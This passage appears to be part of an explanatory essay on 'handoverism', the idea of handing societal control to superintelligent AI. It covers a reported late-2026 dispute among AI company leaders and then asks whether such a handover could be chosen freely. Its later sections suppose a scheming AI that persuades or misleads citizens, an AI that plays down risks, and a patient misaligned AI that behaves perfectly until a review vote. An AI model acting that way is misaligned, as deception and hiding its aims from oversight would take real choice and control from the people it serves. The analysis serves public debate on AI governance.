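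Even someone who welcomed AI replacing humanity would have little reason to rush it. If the resources within reach shrink evenly to nothing over ten billion years, waiting a thousand years for a willing humanity to die out would lose only one ten-millionth of them. This is a strong argument for Tegmark's "descendants" scenario over his "conquerors" scenario.

### The dispute of November 2026

Parekh reports that Scott Alexander distinguished successionism from handoverism in an October essay. Successionism is the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at the expense of human interests. Alexander thinks almost everyone in AI safety opposes it. Handoverism is the view that people should pursue their own interests, but that putting aligned AIs in charge may be the best way to do so. Alexander finds handoverism plausible, and in a passage that Teslo quotes, he suggests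 that people who were convinced that a godlike AI was fully aligned could ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

Parekh also reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside AI companies holds some version of this view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. She had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, so this is an impression, not a survey result. Some of the people she met expected a handover more than they wanted one. A researcher at a large AI company told her that he would prefer a different outcome but could see no other once superintelligence existed.

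Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this attitude the "silent consensus". He told a Harvard audience in October that he despised it, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He argued that its believers would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This suggests they misjudged how fast AI would change things, though they could still be right about the outcome. Ball conceded that he might be wrong if AI-run companies began to outcompete those run by people.

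The argument became a public quarrel in late November, after an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had worked out with Claude. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, responded that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of something a thousand times more capable than themselves in every field. Together, these statements seem to imply that nobody should build such an AI, or at least not in the way companies are now going about it. Wang did call for a path "meaningfully" different from the default one.

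In the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, published on November 25, Mills (2026) reported that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give up some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Her sources described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, hand over authority once it is safe. She contrasted this with a remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman earlier that month: "I want people to have the agency over the future." She also cited Dario Amodei, who had argued in February for letting AI make decisions on which people's lives depend, though he thought society would need time to adapt. In a 2024 essay he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. But he had also said that people should stay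 in charge in many cases, even if they made worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting AI finish a particular task, such as designing a cancer drug. He accused rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without building anything different. Axios stood by its report.

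The two sides' public positions are hard to tell apart. Castro notes that at a conference that same month, Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". All three companies sell systems that do more and more work without supervision, and each has a commercial reason to look like the one that keeps people in charge. Anthropic's shares had begun trading the week before.

Amodei's own view is harder to establish. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that his post did not address his earlier remarks. His comment about life-critical cases fits his distinction between tasks and government quite well, since letting a machine drive a car does not give it political power. The economy he described in 2024 fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he offered it only as one possibility.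 The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found the denial consistent with everything else Amodei had said publicly. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that support for a handover is a reasonable inference from his writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, thinks the companies' problem is that they reject a handover without another plan. Apart from not building superintelligence, he considers the alternatives he has seen either worse than a handover or too unstable to last. Boaz Barak, for example, wants people to stay in control by using trustworthy AIs to monitor the others and keep ahead of them. By Mowshowitz's account, this would require limiting how fast AI improves, and Barak does not know a good way to do that. If Mowshowitz is right, a company can sincerely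 oppose a handover and still cause one.

### A choice or a trick?

For people to choose a handover rather than be manipulated into it, they would need accurate information from sources the AI did not control and the ability to refuse without ruin. It would also help if they could change their minds later. In *AI 2027*, the governments that accept Consensus-1 do so willingly, but they have false information about whom it serves.

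If people approve of an AI's rule after it has taken power, that is poor evidence that they chose it freely. According to the official results, more than 99% of voters in Austria approved union with Germany in April 1938, a month after German troops had marched in. An AI would not need troops to get a similar result. The people in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were bad at noticing falsehoods, so citizens misled by an AI could sincerely say they had made up their own minds.

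Even an honest AI would be hard to clear of suspicion. If it governed better than people, it would have a strong case for its rule and would presumably argue it well, so an honest AI and a scheming one would both have a good record and have persuaded the public. There is also no sharp line between the two. An AI that wanted the best for everyone might play down a frightening but unlikely risk, as doctors once routinely played down bad news to dying patients.

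Pressure can also make a choice less free, even when nobody is lying. A country that hands its army to an AI because its rival has just done so makes its own decision, but has few other options. The same applies to the researcher who told Teslo that he saw no alternative. If enough people believe that a handover is inevitable, they may stop looking for ways to avoid it, and a misaligned AI would gain from encouraging that belief.

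Amodei's line between tasks and government may be easy to cross by accident. Suppose a judge asks an AI which defendants to release before trial. She still signs every order, but she follows its advice in 80% of cases in the first year and 99% in the tenth, because it is nearly always right and overruling it takes an hour of paperwork. If the same thing happened in tax offices and ministries, AI would be governing without anyone having voted to let it.

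It might help to put an AI in charge for a ten-year trial and then vote on whether to continue. A patient, misaligned AI would behave perfectly until the vote, but a clumsier one might reveal its aims before then. The vote would be meaningful only if people could still run the power grid and the courts without the AI, so they would have to keep practising the necessary skills throughout the trial, at considerable expense.

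Voters could also settle the rules in advance, deciding what evidence they would require and what they would never hand over before any AI is persuasive enough to influence the answer. A woman who fears dementia can do something similar by writing down which treatments she would refuse before the illness affects her judgement. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that any legitimate process would have to begin with whether to build a technology meant to replace people at all. He notes that Anthropic once invited about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles that guide Claude, but that companies ask people how they would adjust such systems, not whether they want them.
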